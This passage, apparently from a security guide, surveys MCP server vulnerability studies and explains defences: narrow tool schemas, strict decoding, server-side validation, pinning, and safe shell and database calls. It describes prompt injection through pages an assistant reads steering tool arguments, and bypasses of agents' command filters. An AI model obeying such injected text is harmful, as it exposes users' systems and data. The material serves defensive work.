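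In *ToFu*, Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026) sent hostile values straight to the tools, an approach called fuzzing. They watched for effects that the tool's description ruled out, such as opening a file outside its workspace. A program flagged 508 candidate flaws, which the researchers reproduced, and they read the code to understand what each tool was for. They rejected 103 candidates and merged 152 duplicates, which left 253 flaws in 118 (43.2%) of the 273 servers they could run.

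That percentage covers several kinds of flaw, and most of the 253 have little to do with reaching an internal API:

| Flaw | Number | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reflected output | 115 | The tool returns hostile text unchanged, which matters if a web page later displays it |
| Path traversal | 64 | The tool opens a file outside its permitted folder |
| Log injection | 58 | The caller can forge entries in the server's log |
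| SSRF | 7 | The tool connects to an address it should refuse |
| Data exfiltration | 5 | The tool lets data out that it should protect |
| Command injection | 3 | The shell executes an argument |
| Leftover temporary file | 1 | The tool fails to delete a file after use |

If no two flaws of the same type were in the same server, the seven SSRF flaws would affect 2.6% of the 273 servers and the three command injection flaws would affect 1.1%. The SSRF count is probably somewhat low, because one of the program's checks worked only on servers written in Python. When the researchers turned on every check for every tool, they found another 13 real flaws, including five SSRF flaws in a single WordPress server written in JavaScript.

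### Why the figures differ so much

The percentages in the table below have different denominators, so ranking them from safest to most dangerous would be a mistake.

| Survey | What it counted | Denominator | Method | Were findings verified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padilla | 29 servers flagged for SSRF (7.0%); 38 for command or SQL injection (9.2%) | 414 live servers | Automated calls to tools | By hand for 68 advisories; the rest are estimates |
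| Zhou and colleagues | 3,233 servers without authentication (40.5%) | 7,973 live servers | Search engines and an MCP handshake | A check of 100 servers found one that was not an MCP server |
| Oliveira and Fiser | 93 exploitable flaws (4.1%) | 2,287 flags from an AI audit | AI agents reading source code | Yes, by hand |
| TrendAI | 2,259 servers with suspected flaws (23.3%) | 9,695 servers in directories | Findings from the same AI audit | No individual check reported |
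| Sun and colleagues | 106 flaws (0.27%) | 39,884 repositories | Static analysis, then prompts to a model | Yes, by a visible effect |
| Ananto and colleagues | 118 servers with a flaw of any kind (43.2%) | 273 servers that ran | Hostile values sent to tools | Yes, by hand |

Security companies have published much higher figures for particular flaws. In a collection of MCP statistics, the training company Practical DevSecOps cites Endor Labs as finding that 82% of 2,614 MCP implementations "use file operations prone to path traversal". But any tool that opens files has to use a file operation, which becomes a flaw only if the tool fails to keep the path inside the permitted folder.

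The reported share of affected servers falls as the definition becomes stricter. Securin (2025), another security company, reported path traversal vulnerabilities in 1,219 servers, nearly half of those it scanned. Ananto and colleagues confirmed 64 cases, which would affect at most 23% of the servers in their sample, and fewer because some servers had several. The three samples are different, so the definition cannot account for the whole drop, but the share of servers that use a risky function is not a substitute for the share that have a flaw.

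The same collection gives BlueRock Security's figure for SSRF as 36.7% of more than 7,000 servers. It also attributes two figures to Equixly, 43% of tested servers for command injection and 30% for SSRF, without a sample size. These numbers are second-hand, and the entries don't explain what qualified a server as vulnerable. A count of tools that accept any address would produce a much larger number than a count of tools that had connected to a forbidden one. The surveys with published methods give far lower rates:

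| Source | SSRF | Command injection | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ananto and colleagues | At most 2.6% | At most 1.1% | Verified |
| TrendAI | At most 4.4% | At most 4.9% | Suspected |
| Padilla | 7.0% | 9.2%, including SQL injection | Suspected |
| Equixly, as listed by Practical DevSecOps | 30% | 43% | Method not stated in the list |
| BlueRock, as listed by Practical DevSecOps | 36.7% | Not listed | Method not stated in the list |

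For SSRF, about 3% to 7% of public servers is a more reasonable starting point than 36.7%. This estimate is rough because the lower figure comes from a small sample and the upper one from unverified flags.

Different testing tools give different results on the same servers. Ananto and colleagues ran several other programs on their 273 servers. Sun and colleagues' program confirmed an exploit in 11 (4.0%), Cisco's scanner flagged 46 (16.8%), and CodeQL, a general static analysis tool, flagged 95 (34.8%). A review by a language model flagged 119, close to the 118 from fuzzing, but only 71 servers were in both groups.

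Fuzzing revealed a server-side request forgery (SSRF) flaw in a server called directus-mcp. The program by Sun and colleagues also flagged a possible flaw there, but did not confirm it because the model called the tool with a harmless public address. The same program counted it as an exploit when a tool for running AppleScript, Apple's scripting language, ran a script that read a system file. Ananto and colleagues did not count this, because the tool is meant to run scripts. Four of the 11 confirmed exploits involved tools of this type.

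Without those four, the rate is 7 of 273, or 2.6%, still about ten times the 0.27% that Sun and colleagues found with the same method in a much larger collection. They counted only previously unknown flaws, which may explain part of the difference. The makeup of the samples probably matters too, because the smaller one contained only servers that could run and complete a call, while the larger one contained whatever was on GitHub.

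Many of those repositories are not in use. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) examined 8,401 projects from six MCP marketplaces and classified more than half as low-value or abandoned. Even among more promising projects, most do not run without further work. Ananto and colleagues found 1,404 unarchived GitHub projects with at least ten stars that offered a tool, but could get a successful reply from only 273. Some of the others needed an account with an outside service, so they may work well for their owners.

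Repository counts can also understate exposure. A popular server may run on thousands of computers but counts once, the same as a student project that nobody installed. Finding out how many running tools are vulnerable would require weighting each flaw by the number of installations, and GitHub stars are a poor substitute for that number.

Two scans of similar size again show how definitions affect reported rates. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) describes one academic study as the first large-scale study of its kind. That study used static analysis on 1,899 open-source servers and reported general software vulnerabilities in 7.2% of them. Practical DevSecOps lists a scan by AgentSeal in which 66% of 1,808 servers had "some security finding". A finding can be much less serious than a vulnerability, so both results may be correct.

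Collections of known vulnerabilities can't show how common flaws are, because they contain only cases that somebody found and reported, and people may report severe ones more readily. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) analysed 24 validated vulnerabilities and found that 14 (58.3%) were critical. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) gathered 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers from public records and project discussions. In the first collection, 14 vulnerabilities appear to date from January 2025 only because the researchers assigned that month to records that gave just a year.

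Despite these differences, the surveys mostly describe familiar types of flaw. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of 21,643 MCP servers, calls the weaknesses "mundane". Developers already have established ways to prevent SQL injection, path traversal and SSRF.

### Evidence of real attacks

The number of vulnerable servers doesn't measure how often attackers exploit them. In most of the confirmed cases above, researchers carried out the exploit themselves, often on their own copy of a server. The customer database that Zhou and colleagues found was open to anyone, but they report no evidence that a criminal had used it.

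The attack campaign described earlier, which Amazon's decoy servers recorded, suggests that an exposed tool may receive hostile requests even if its owner never advertised it. But a decoy contains nothing of value, so its records can't show how often attacks on real applications succeed.

### Functions inside private applications

The largest gap in this evidence is private tools. Internet scans and surveys of GitHub miss a function like `fetch_page` when a developer writes it inside a company's own application, because the developer publishes neither an address nor source code. They also miss MCP servers that run only on a company's internal network.

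Servers on people's own computers are also difficult to measure. Padilla notes that an internet scan cannot reach these local servers, which may make up most MCP deployments. Researchers can read a local server's code if it is public, but the code doesn't show which folders a user has shared with the server or which passwords the server can access.

*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* comes closer to addressing this gap because it examines the applications that use tools instead of the servers that provide them. It covers how developers build human approval into those applications, but not the security of servers or attacks such as prompt injection.

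Rates from public servers may overstate or understate how exposed private tools are. A company may review its code carefully and keep strangers off its network, whereas the public samples contain many experiments. But private tools often have access to more valuable systems, and a developer who expects only colleagues to use a tool may leave out checks. The exposed customer database was one such internal tool, and it entered the survey only because someone had mistakenly made it public. The 316 servers behind enterprise access controls may resemble private tools more closely than the rest of that sample, but the researchers could not test them. To estimate its own exposure, a company therefore has to examine what each tool accepts and can reach, rather than apply a public percentage to the number of tools it runs.

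## Designing narrow tools and strict schemas

A developer who writes a tool decides which arguments the model fills in and what values they can take. For example, the server has to check an address on every call only if the model can choose it. Before narrowing any tool, the developer needs to know what the existing ones can do.

### Taking an inventory

An inventory has one row per tool, which records who can influence the tool's arguments, what the tool can reach, which credential it holds and whether it changes anything. Suppose the documentation assistant has `fetch_page` and two other tools, one that searches the manuals and one that opens support tickets.

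| Tool | Who can influence its arguments | What it can reach | Credential | Does it change anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `fetch_page` | Customers; anyone who writes text that the assistant reads | Public websites, the internal network, the metadata service | The machine's role, through the metadata service | Not by design, but some internal services act on a plain request |
| `search_manuals` | The same people | The search index | A read-only key | No |
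| `open_ticket` | The same people | The ticket system | An account that can create, edit and delete tickets | Yes |

The second column is the same for every tool because a forum post that the assistant reads through `fetch_page` can affect the arguments of `open_ticket`. If a tool server accepts requests from outside the application, its direct callers belong in this column too. *Rogue Agents*, a blog post by Twilio, which sells communication APIs, advises developers to list every place where text they don't control enters the application, including API responses. A ticket system's responses, for example, contain text that customers wrote.

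The third column should list everything the tool's process can connect to, which may be far more than the tool needs. The tool's credential may also grant more permissions than necessary. For example, the account behind `open_ticket` can delete tickets, although the tool only creates them.

A tool argument can determine where a request goes even when its name doesn't suggest it. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a flaw in Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases that let a crafted path parameter send requests to internal or external endpoints. A developer who searched the schemas only for fields called `url` would have missed this parameter.

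### Replacing a web address with a choice of 40 documents

Suppose the company finds that customers' questions nearly always lead the assistant to the same 40 documents. It can then replace `fetch_page` with a tool that accepts a document's identifier. The definition below shows three of the 40.

```json
{
  "name": "read_document",
  "description": "Return the text of one product document.",
  "inputSchema": {
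    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "document_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["install-linux", "install-windows", "connect-database"]
      },
      "max_chars": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 20000 }
    },
    "required": ["document_id"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The addresses move into the server's code, where the model can't change them. In this sketch, `validate` and `download` stand for functions the developer supplies.

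```python
DOCUMENTS = {
    "install-linux": "https://docs.example.com/install/linux",
    "install-windows": "https://docs.example.com/install/windows",
    "connect-database": "https://docs.example.com/database",
}

def read_document(arguments):
    validate(arguments, SCHEMA)
    address = DOCUMENTS[arguments["document_id"]]
    limit = arguments.get("max_chars", 5000)
    return download(address)[:limit]
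```

The code should generate the schema's list from the keys of `DOCUMENTS`, so that the two still match when someone adds a document.

The model can now request only 40 specific documents, and the validator rejects any call that contains the metadata address. The redesign also stops an attacker from sending stolen data out in an address, because a choice among 40 identifiers carries at most about 5.3 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of 40) and the request goes to the company's own documentation site.

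The download function still needs an address check because it might follow a redirect to another host. Outsiders can also still get instructions to the model if they can edit or comment on any of the 40 documents.

The assistant also loses the ability to read forum threads. If customers need that, the company can keep `fetch_page` as a separate tool and run it on a machine with no role and no route to the internal network. A tool that accepts any address is much less dangerous if it can reach only public sites. Some tools can instead accept addresses only on specific hosts. According to Stanciuc, the database company Weaviate fixed a similar flaw by restricting the endpoint settings of its Google module to Google's API hosts.

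Listing documents in the schema becomes impractical when there are thousands of them. A search tool can instead return identifiers, and a second tool can accept one of them. The schema then checks only the identifier's form, so the server has to check whether the document exists and whether this customer may read it.

The same method works for values other than addresses. Twilio compares the model to a web browser. A shop would not trust a price sent by the browser, so it takes the item's identifier and looks up the price itself. If an assistant's purchase tool accepts a price, someone may persuade the model to sell a truck for $1. Twilio's AI Assistants product adds the user's identity, which the model does not control, to each request, so a tool for sending text messages can look up the user's phone number instead of accepting one from the model. In general, a developer should leave out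 of the schema any value that the server can determine itself.

### The JPMorgan case

JPMorgan Chase publishes an MCP server that searches documentation. According to Stanciuc, the server had two tools that fetched content, but only one checked the domain against an allowlist. The other fetched any address the caller supplied. JPMorgan had forked the component from an AWS project that never fetched the caller's address.

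These details come from Mohiuddin, who reported the flaw to JPMorgan. He says the flaw is of medium severity and that the bank's disclosure team confirmed it and deployed a fix.

The allowlist in the first tool suggests that somebody had considered the risk, but a check inside one function doesn't protect other functions. An inventory therefore needs a row for each tool, not just for each server. Developers can also put the check in a single download function that every tool uses, so that new tools get the check automatically.

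The AWS original needed no such check because callers could not give it an address to fetch. Once the fork had a tool that fetched addresses supplied by callers, any earlier security review of the original no longer applied to the fork. A team that adapts someone else's tool should therefore compare the two schemas and look closely at each argument that is new or accepts more values than the original.

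### Writing the schema

JSON Schema, the language in which MCP tools describe their arguments, has keywords for most simple limits.

| Keyword | What it limits | A call it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| `type` | The kind of value | `max_chars` is the word "many" |
| `enum` | The value, to a fixed list | `document_id` is an internal address |
| `minimum`, `maximum` | The size of a number | `max_chars` is 900 million |
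| `maxLength` | The length of a text | A search text of two million characters |
| `pattern` | The form of a text | An order number that contains a quotation mark |
| `required` | Which fields the caller may omit | `document_id` is missing |
| `additionalProperties: false` | Fields the schema doesn't name | The call has an extra field called `url` |

JSON Schema accepts unknown fields unless the developer forbids them, which must be done separately for each nested object. An extra field does no harm if the tool ignores it. But suppose a refund tool has the fields `order_id` and `reason`, and its code forwards all the arguments it receives to an internal API that also accepts `amount`. A caller can then choose the size of the refund by adding `amount`.

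A pattern matches anywhere in the text unless it marks the start and end. For example, `[0-9]{8}` accepts any text containing eight digits in a row, so a field that should hold exactly eight digits needs `^[0-9]{8}$`. The keyword `format`, which can declare a text to be a web address or a date, has no effect in many validators unless the developer turns it on. Even then, it accepts internal addresses, because they are also well-formed web addresses.

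Length and size limits mainly protect the server's memory and running time. They do little against injection, since a harmful command can be very short.

JSON Schema can't compare two fields, so it can't require a start date to come before an end date. It also can't check a value against a company's records. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP02 Validate tool inputs and outputs*, a guide for developers of agents, leaves such checks to the tool's own code and to other layers. One such layer is a gateway, a program between the application and its tools. It can enforce business rules such as a maximum payment, and the company can then change the maximum without redeploying the tool.

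### How strict decoding works

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it picks one. With strict decoding, the software first works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output, sets the probability of all the others to zero, and rescales the rest to add up to one.

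Let $x$ be the text so far, $p(t \mid x)$ the model's probability for the next token $t$, and $A(x)$ the set of tokens that can continue $x$ towards an output that fits the schema. The software then picks the next token with probability

$$
q(t \mid x) =
\begin{cases}
\dfrac{p(t \mid x)}{\sum_{u \in A(x)} p(u \mid x)} & \text{if } t \in A(x) \\
0 & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

Suppose the model has just written the opening quotation mark of `document_id`, and only four tokens have a non-negligible probability. The two allowed tokens have a combined probability of 0.40, so the software divides each one's probability by 0.40.

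| Next token | Model's probability | Can it begin a listed identifier? | Probability after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| `http` | 0.50 | No | 0 |
| `install` | 0.30 | Yes | 0.75 |
| `connect` | 0.10 | Yes | 0.25 |
| `billing` | 0.10 | No | 0 |

Strict decoding also controls field names. The software developer Ronacher gives the example of a file-editing tool whose schema allows only the fields `oldText` and `newText`. Strict decoding can prevent the model from adding a field such as `in_file`. Without strict decoding, Ronacher writes, the model is "merely following a learned convention".

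In the table, half of the model's probability was on the start of a web address, perhaps because of an instruction in a forum post. Without strict decoding, the model might have produced a malformed call, and the server would have recorded an error that someone could investigate. Strict decoding makes the call safer, but the developer loses that warning sign because the server receives an ordinary request for an installation guide.

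Rescaling at every step can also favour an identifier to which the model gave a low probability. Suppose the model gives `install` and `upgrade` a probability of 0.5 each. After `install`, it gives 0.9 to `-macos`, which isn't on the list, and 0.1 to `-linux`. After `upgrade`, it gives 0.9 to `-linux`. By these probabilities, `upgrade-linux` (0.45) is nine times as likely as `install-linux` (0.05). But the software picks the first token without taking the second into account, so it picks `install` half the time. If `-linux` is then the only allowed continuation with any real probability, the result is `install-linux`. Each identifier therefore comes up about half the time.

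A valid but wrong identifier can make a tool that reads manuals return some wrong pages. The same error could do serious damage in a tool that chooses which account to close, so the application should show the user the choice before acting on it.

### Validating again on the server

AWS says that strict tool use on Amazon Bedrock, its service for running models, makes parameters "always conform" to the schema, but it still recommends that the application check them again.

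A model can reach its output limit in the middle of a call, leaving text in which every token is valid but the closing bracket is missing. The application should check why the model stopped and discard an unfinished call. Some libraries repair broken JSON by adding the missing quotation marks and brackets, which is risky here. If the output stops partway through a folder's path, the repaired call may name the parent folder, and a tool that deletes folders would then delete too much.

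Providers also support different parts of JSON Schema. In the forum post *Tool Calling Specification Violation on Moonshot API*, a developer of the coding assistant Kilocode complained that Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, rejected tool definitions containing the standard types `boolean` and `null`. The post was about an older model, K2-Thinking, and Moonshot may have changed this since. A developer may respond by simplifying the schema until the provider accepts it, but the simplified version enforces less, so the server should keep the full version and check every call against it.

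Strict decoding also does nothing about direct callers or about unsafe values that fit the schema.

The second check can use the same schema as the first. Twilio's product, for example, describes a tool's inputs to the model with a set of type definitions and validates the model's arguments against those definitions before it contacts the developer's API.

When the server refuses a call, a hostile user may be able to read the error message. AWS recommends naming the category of failure but leaving out infrastructure details and stack traces (records of which functions were running when a program failed). The model still needs enough information to correct a mistake, so a good rule is to describe only what the caller sent, not what the server found. "`max_chars` must be between 1 and 20000" reveals only what the schema already states. "Connection to 10.0.3.7 refused for user docs_admin" gives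 an attacker an internal address and an account name, so it belongs in the server's log. For the same reason, a request for another customer's order should produce the same message as a request for an order that doesn't exist.

Successful results need size limits too. AWS advises capping large outputs and logging each truncation, because the model may otherwise mistake a partial result for a complete one.

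### How often models break the schema

The rate of malformed calls depends heavily on the software that runs the model. Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so other companies can run them. It also publishes a test that sends the same requests to any provider. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports a developer's results from running this test on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models. Each run had about 4,000 requests, many of which needed no tool.

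| Where the model ran | Tool calls | Schema errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's API | 1,286 | 0 | 0% |
| Moonshot's Turbo API | 1,301 | 0 | 0% |
| vLLM before fixes | 248 | 30 | 12.1% |
| vLLM after fixes | 1,325 | 318 | 24.0% |

If the calls are independent, zero errors in 1,286 calls is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 0.2%.

At first, vLLM left out the marker that opens the model's turn, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text and made few calls of any kind. Fixing this and another formatting fault raised the number of valid calls from 218 to 1,007, but the number of faulty calls also rose, and the error rate doubled. A tool can therefore have a low error rate because the model seldom manages to call it.

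The article attributes the remaining errors to calls for tools that were not in the current request. For example, the model called an image generator that appeared earlier in the conversation but was no longer available. Moonshot's API prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which uses strict decoding to limit the model to the tools in the request. vLLM had no equivalent at the time.

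This kind of error can be a security problem. If an application keeps all its functions in one table and runs whichever one the model names, a customer's conversation could trigger a tool that the application offers only to staff. The application should instead look up the name in the list of tools it sent with that request.

The vLLM figures come from older versions of the program and the model, so today's rates may be quite different, but the underlying problem persisted for some time. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, which accompanied the later K2.6 model, reports widespread differences between Moonshot's own API and those of other providers. Moonshot's team traced many early complaints to wrong decoding settings. Its newer test suite measures how many calls fit the schema and how consistently a provider triggers tool calls. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* explains that the original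 test treats Moonshot's API as the standard, so its consistency score measures agreement with Moonshot, not whether a call was the right decision.

OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many model providers, has collected broader data since August 2025. For every tool call a model returns, it checks whether the text is valid JSON, whether the request included a tool of that name, and whether the arguments fit the schema. OpenRouter shows the error rate on each model's page and sends less traffic to providers with high error rates. Its validator uses Draft 7, an older version of JSON Schema, and ignores keywords introduced later, so a call that violates only those keywords would count as correct.

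Anyone choosing a provider should test it with their own tools, because schemas differ in difficulty. A short, flat list of fields gives a model fewer chances to make a mistake than objects nested several levels deep.

### Flaws in the parser

A parser turns the model's text into a function name and arguments. It handles untrusted text before the tool server receives anything, so the server's checks can't protect the parser.

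vLLM has a separate parser for each family of models. The one for Qwen3-Coder, a coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba, used Python's `eval()` function to convert some arguments. `eval()` runs the text it receives as program code. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, explains that any logged-in user could run code on the server by getting the model to pass that code as an argument. OSV rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10. A parser only needs to read data, and Python has functions that do this without running anything.

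CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer-incident response centre, lists three conditions for the flaw. The operator had to enable tool calling and select the Qwen3-Coder parser, and the argument's type had to be missing from the schema or unknown to the parser. The flaw affected versions from 0.10.0 up to but not including 0.10.1.1.

The last condition makes schema design part of the defence. Calls to a tool would not have reached `eval()` if the developer had given every argument a type that the parser recognised. But a developer who deleted a type because another provider rejected it could have exposed the tool to this flaw on vLLM.

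Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* rates the same flaw important but not critical, because the attacker needs valid login credentials. That is reasonable if only trusted staff can send requests to the model. But a public application such as the documentation assistant logs in to vLLM itself and passes on whatever customers type. A customer, or the author of a page that the assistant reads, might therefore have been able to supply the code without an account on the model server. Operators of such applications should treat the flaw as more urgent than Red Hat's rating suggests.

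Another vLLM parser had the opposite fault and rejected usable calls. Kimi models label each call with an identifier such as `functions.search:2`, and the parser split it at the full stop to find the tool's name. When the model wrote `search:2` instead, the parser failed and vLLM discarded the call. Moonshot's API makes non-standard identifiers less likely by rewriting those already in the conversation before the model reads it. A parser can safely accept small variations in an identifier as long as the application still checks the resulting name against the request's list of tools.

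### Pinning tool definitions

A developer who reviews another organisation's tool approves it as it stands on that day. The public MCP registry, from which applications find servers, doesn't guarantee that the tool will stay the same. *Same Name, Different Server* compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers in the registry that had published more than one:

| What changed between versions | Servers | Share of 8,900 |
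|---|---|---|
| Description, packages or endpoint (any change) | 4,547 | 51.1% |
| Meaning or destination, under the same identifiers ("silent") | about 3,600 | 40.6% |
| The server's description | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| The host of the remote endpoint | 370 | 4.2% |

The 40.6% figure for silent changes is probably less alarming than it looks, because the census counts every rewritten description as silent, even if the rewrite only corrects a spelling mistake or mentions a new feature. The 370 changes of host matter more, because an application that follows the registry would start sending its calls, and perhaps its credentials, to a different machine. Most of these changes were probably routine moves, according to the census, but neither the registry nor an application can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

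Servers with silent changes had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding in the study's scan of source code. The changes may not have caused the weaknesses, since a carelessly run project may have both. Many findings from this kind of scan are false alarms.

The registry stores no tool definitions, so the census could not count how many servers had changed a tool's description or schema, which are the changes that matter most for validation. A server could replace a list of 40 documents with a free-form address without changing its registry entry.

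Developers can protect themselves by pinning, which means recording what they approved and refusing anything different. The census recommends pinning the endpoint's host and the package's digest, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. An application should also save each tool's name, description and schema at the time of approval. Each time it connects, it should request the current list and compare it with the saved one. If a definition has changed, the application should block that tool and show a reviewer the difference. Comparing tools one by one is better than comparing a single digest of the whole list, because an MCP server may legitimately offer different tools to different users.

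The reviewer should then update the tool's row in the inventory. This is a regular task because changes can come quickly. Among servers that changed at all, the median time to the first change was less than a day.

Pinning a local package keeps its own code from changing, but the package may still download unpinned components. Pinning also holds back security updates until someone reviews the new version and updates the pin. For a remote server, a developer can pin only the host and the tool definitions. The operator can change the code behind them at any time, so a tool may start doing something else with its arguments while its name, description and schema stay the same.

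## Checking arguments before they reach a shell, database, file or interpreter

Even a narrow schema usually leaves some arguments as free text, such as a search phrase or a file path, which the tool then passes to other software. A shell, database or language interpreter can read text as instructions, and a file system reads it as a location on disk. If the tool pastes an argument into a longer command, the software that receives the command can't distinguish the developer's text from the model's.

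The most reliable defence is to pass the argument separately from the command or query, so that no software has to separate them later. Web developers have done this for decades. Several of the tools below combined the two into one text first and then checked it for dangerous content.

### Shells

A shell splits a line of text into words and treats certain characters as instructions, such as a semicolon, which ends one command and starts another. Suppose the documentation assistant searches its manuals with `grep`, a standard program for finding text in files. The first version below gives the shell a single string, while the second starts `grep` directly with a list of arguments.

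```python
# Unsafe: the shell reads the customer's phrase as part of the command
subprocess.run(f"grep -rn {phrase} /srv/docs", shell=True)

# Safer: no shell, a fixed program and separate arguments
subprocess.run(
    ["/usr/bin/grep", "-rnF", "-e", phrase, "--", "/srv/docs"],
    capture_output=True,
    timeout=10,
)
```

In the second version, `grep` receives the phrase as one argument, whatever characters it contains, so a semicolon is just text to search for. The full path `/usr/bin/grep` matters because, given only a name, the operating system looks through several folders for a matching program, and someone who can write to one of those folders could put a different `grep` there. Windows, however, may run batch files through a shell even when the developer passes a list.

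A program can still be unsafe when it is called without a shell. Most command-line programs treat an argument that begins with a hyphen as an option. `grep` has an option that reads its search patterns from a file, and `find` has options that delete the files it finds or run another program. A list of permitted programs is therefore a weak defence if the model can also choose the options.

In the safer version, `-e` makes `grep` treat the next argument as the search phrase even if it begins with a hyphen. `--` marks the end of the options, and `-F` turns off `grep`'s own pattern language. Not every program supports `--`, so a developer has to check the manual or refuse values that begin with a hyphen.

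A common mistake is to keep the command string and search it for dangerous text. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) summarises a survey in which the security company Adversa AI got past the command filters of all but one of the agents it tested. The filters checked commands as written, but Bash transforms commands before executing them.

### A package name that ran as a command

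The AgentCore flaws that let BeyondTrust's researchers obtain a role's credentials show how hard it is to make a command string safe. The helper function `install_packages()` inserted each package name into a shell command for pip, Python's package installer. *A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026) describes three successive versions of the function's check on the name.

| Versions of the software kit | Check on the package name | What got through |
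|---|---|---|
| 1.1.3 to 1.6.0 | Refuse five characters: semicolon, ampersand, pipe, backtick and dollar sign | A line break, after which the shell starts a new command |
| 1.6.1 to 1.18.0 | Accept only text shaped like a package name | Almost anything inside the square brackets that list a package's optional extras |
| 1.18.1 onwards | Apply a tighter pattern and quote each name so that the shell reads it as text | No reported bypass |

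The first check was a blocklist that left out one item. The second was an allowlist, which is usually the better choice, but it checked the text in brackets less strictly than the package name. BeyondTrust's researcher Sergio Garcia put a shell command inside the brackets, and the shell ran it before pip started.

AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026) identifies the most critical case of the first flaw as a pip option that makes the installer fetch packages from a server the attacker chooses. Another option could read files in the sandbox and expose them. These options need none of the five forbidden characters, so adding the line break to the blocklist would not have been enough. Quoting alone doesn't stop them either, because the shell removes the quotation marks and pip still receives an option. The pattern has to reject names that begin with a hyphen.

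AWS released version 1.6.1 in April 2026. In its 17 June bulletin, AWS said that this version fixed the first flaw and advised customers to upgrade to the latest version, which at the time still had the second flaw. AWS fixed the second flaw in version 1.18.1 in July and announced the fix on the 23rd in *CVE-2026-16796* (2026). Customers who had followed the June advice therefore had to upgrade again. AWS scored both flaws 7.3 out of 10 on version 3.1 of CVSS, the standard severity scale, and 8.4 on version 4.0.

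AWS's advice for customers who couldn't upgrade also became stricter. In June it told them to keep outside text away from the function and use a fixed list of approved packages. In July it told them to keep out model-generated names too. Applications that must accept new names should check them against the naming rules of PyPI, the public index of Python packages, and allow only comma-separated identifiers in the brackets.

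Checking a package name against a fixed list of allowed packages is safer than checking only that it follows the naming rules. A hostile package can have a valid name, and installing some packages runs code they contain.

The values in a field that looks harmless in a schema, such as `packages`, may not come from the user. Infosecurity Magazine lists untrusted content that an agent has processed and dependency files in an untrusted repository as other sources. A developer who asks an agent to try a downloaded project may never see the names of the packages it installs.

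### Databases

A tool that builds a database query by joining pieces of text has the same problem as one that builds a shell command that way. The tool should instead bind parameters, which means writing the query with placeholders and passing the values to the database driver separately.

```python
cursor.execute(
    "SELECT title, body FROM manuals WHERE product = %s LIMIT 20",
    (arguments["product"],),
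)
```

Here `%s` is a placeholder and the product name is a value, so a quotation mark in the name can't end the condition and begin a new one. Code that puts the name into the query with Python's ordinary string formatting looks similar but lacks this protection.

Databases generally accept placeholders only for values, not for the names of tables, columns or databases. A tool should therefore look up any such name in a list of permitted ones and refuse anything else. Developers who bind every value can easily overlook names.

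Akamai, a web infrastructure and security company, found this kind of flaw in the MCP server for Apache Doris, a database for fast analysis of large datasets. The server had more protection than most. It verified each user's access token, assigned the user one of four clearance levels, and ran a validator on every query. But its query function put an unchecked `db_name` argument in front of the query, so an attacker could write complete SQL statements in that argument.

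The validator received the combined text but checked only the first portion, so it missed those statements. Anyone who gained access to a connected client could therefore run their own commands on the database. Akamai reported the flaw, CVE-2025-66335, to Apache on 27 November 2025, and Apache issued a patch on 30 December. Versions 0.6 and earlier are vulnerable.

Akamai found a simpler text check in an MCP server that the company StarTree maintains for another database, Apache Pinot. The server accepted any query that began with `SELECT`, the SQL command for reading data. This check doesn't limit which tables a query can read. It also doesn't prove that a query is read-only, because in many databases a `SELECT` can call functions that change data.

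The Pinot server also required no login when operators turned on HTTP access. Akamai says this could allow "a full remote takeover of the database", and the flaw received the maximum severity score of 10. The check Akamai describes would certainly have let a stranger read any table the server could read, but Akamai explains less clearly how an attacker would go from reading data to controlling the database.

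Akamai contacted StarTree on 30 September 2025. Two weeks later, StarTree added optional OAuth for HTTP access, which helps only operators who enable it. According to Akamai, OAuth reduces the severity but leaves the weak query check in the code.

The third flaw involved only authentication. A server for Alibaba's managed database service let anyone who could connect search its stored descriptions of tables. The descriptions may contain table names and column definitions, which would help someone write a more damaging query elsewhere. Alibaba called the flaw "not applicable" and declined to fix it. Akamai referred it to the CERT Coordination Center, which helps handle vulnerability reports.

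Akamai examined about 300 official MCP servers with an automated, AI-supported program, and it calls these three representative of a broader problem. But three in 300 is only 1%, and the program may have missed flaws in the others. The cases show how such checks can fail, but they are weaker evidence of how often this happens.

To make a tool read-only, a developer should give it a database account that can't write. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, the administrator could create such an account for the manuals like this:

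```sql
CREATE ROLE manuals_reader LOGIN;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA help TO manuals_reader;
GRANT SELECT ON help.manuals TO manuals_reader;
```

If a tool's database account has permission only to read a table, the database refuses the account's attempts to change it, however the caller disguises the query. The administrator still has to check which permissions the account inherits, because PostgreSQL gives every account some by default, including the right to run many functions. Making a connection read-only by default is weaker protection, since the query itself may be able to turn that setting off.

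The database account's permissions matter most when the model writes the whole query, as in OpenAI's 2023 example. Binding parameters can't help in that case because the argument is meant to be code. The developer can limit the damage with an account that can access only selected tables, a time limit for each query and a maximum number of rows. If the tool only has to answer a few kinds of question, it is safer to write those queries in advance and let the model choose one and supply the values.

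### Files

A path can lead outside the folder it appears to be in. Two dots mean "go up one folder", so `/srv/docs/../secrets.txt` leads to `/srv/secrets.txt`. A symbolic link, a folder entry that redirects to another path, can lead anywhere on the disk.

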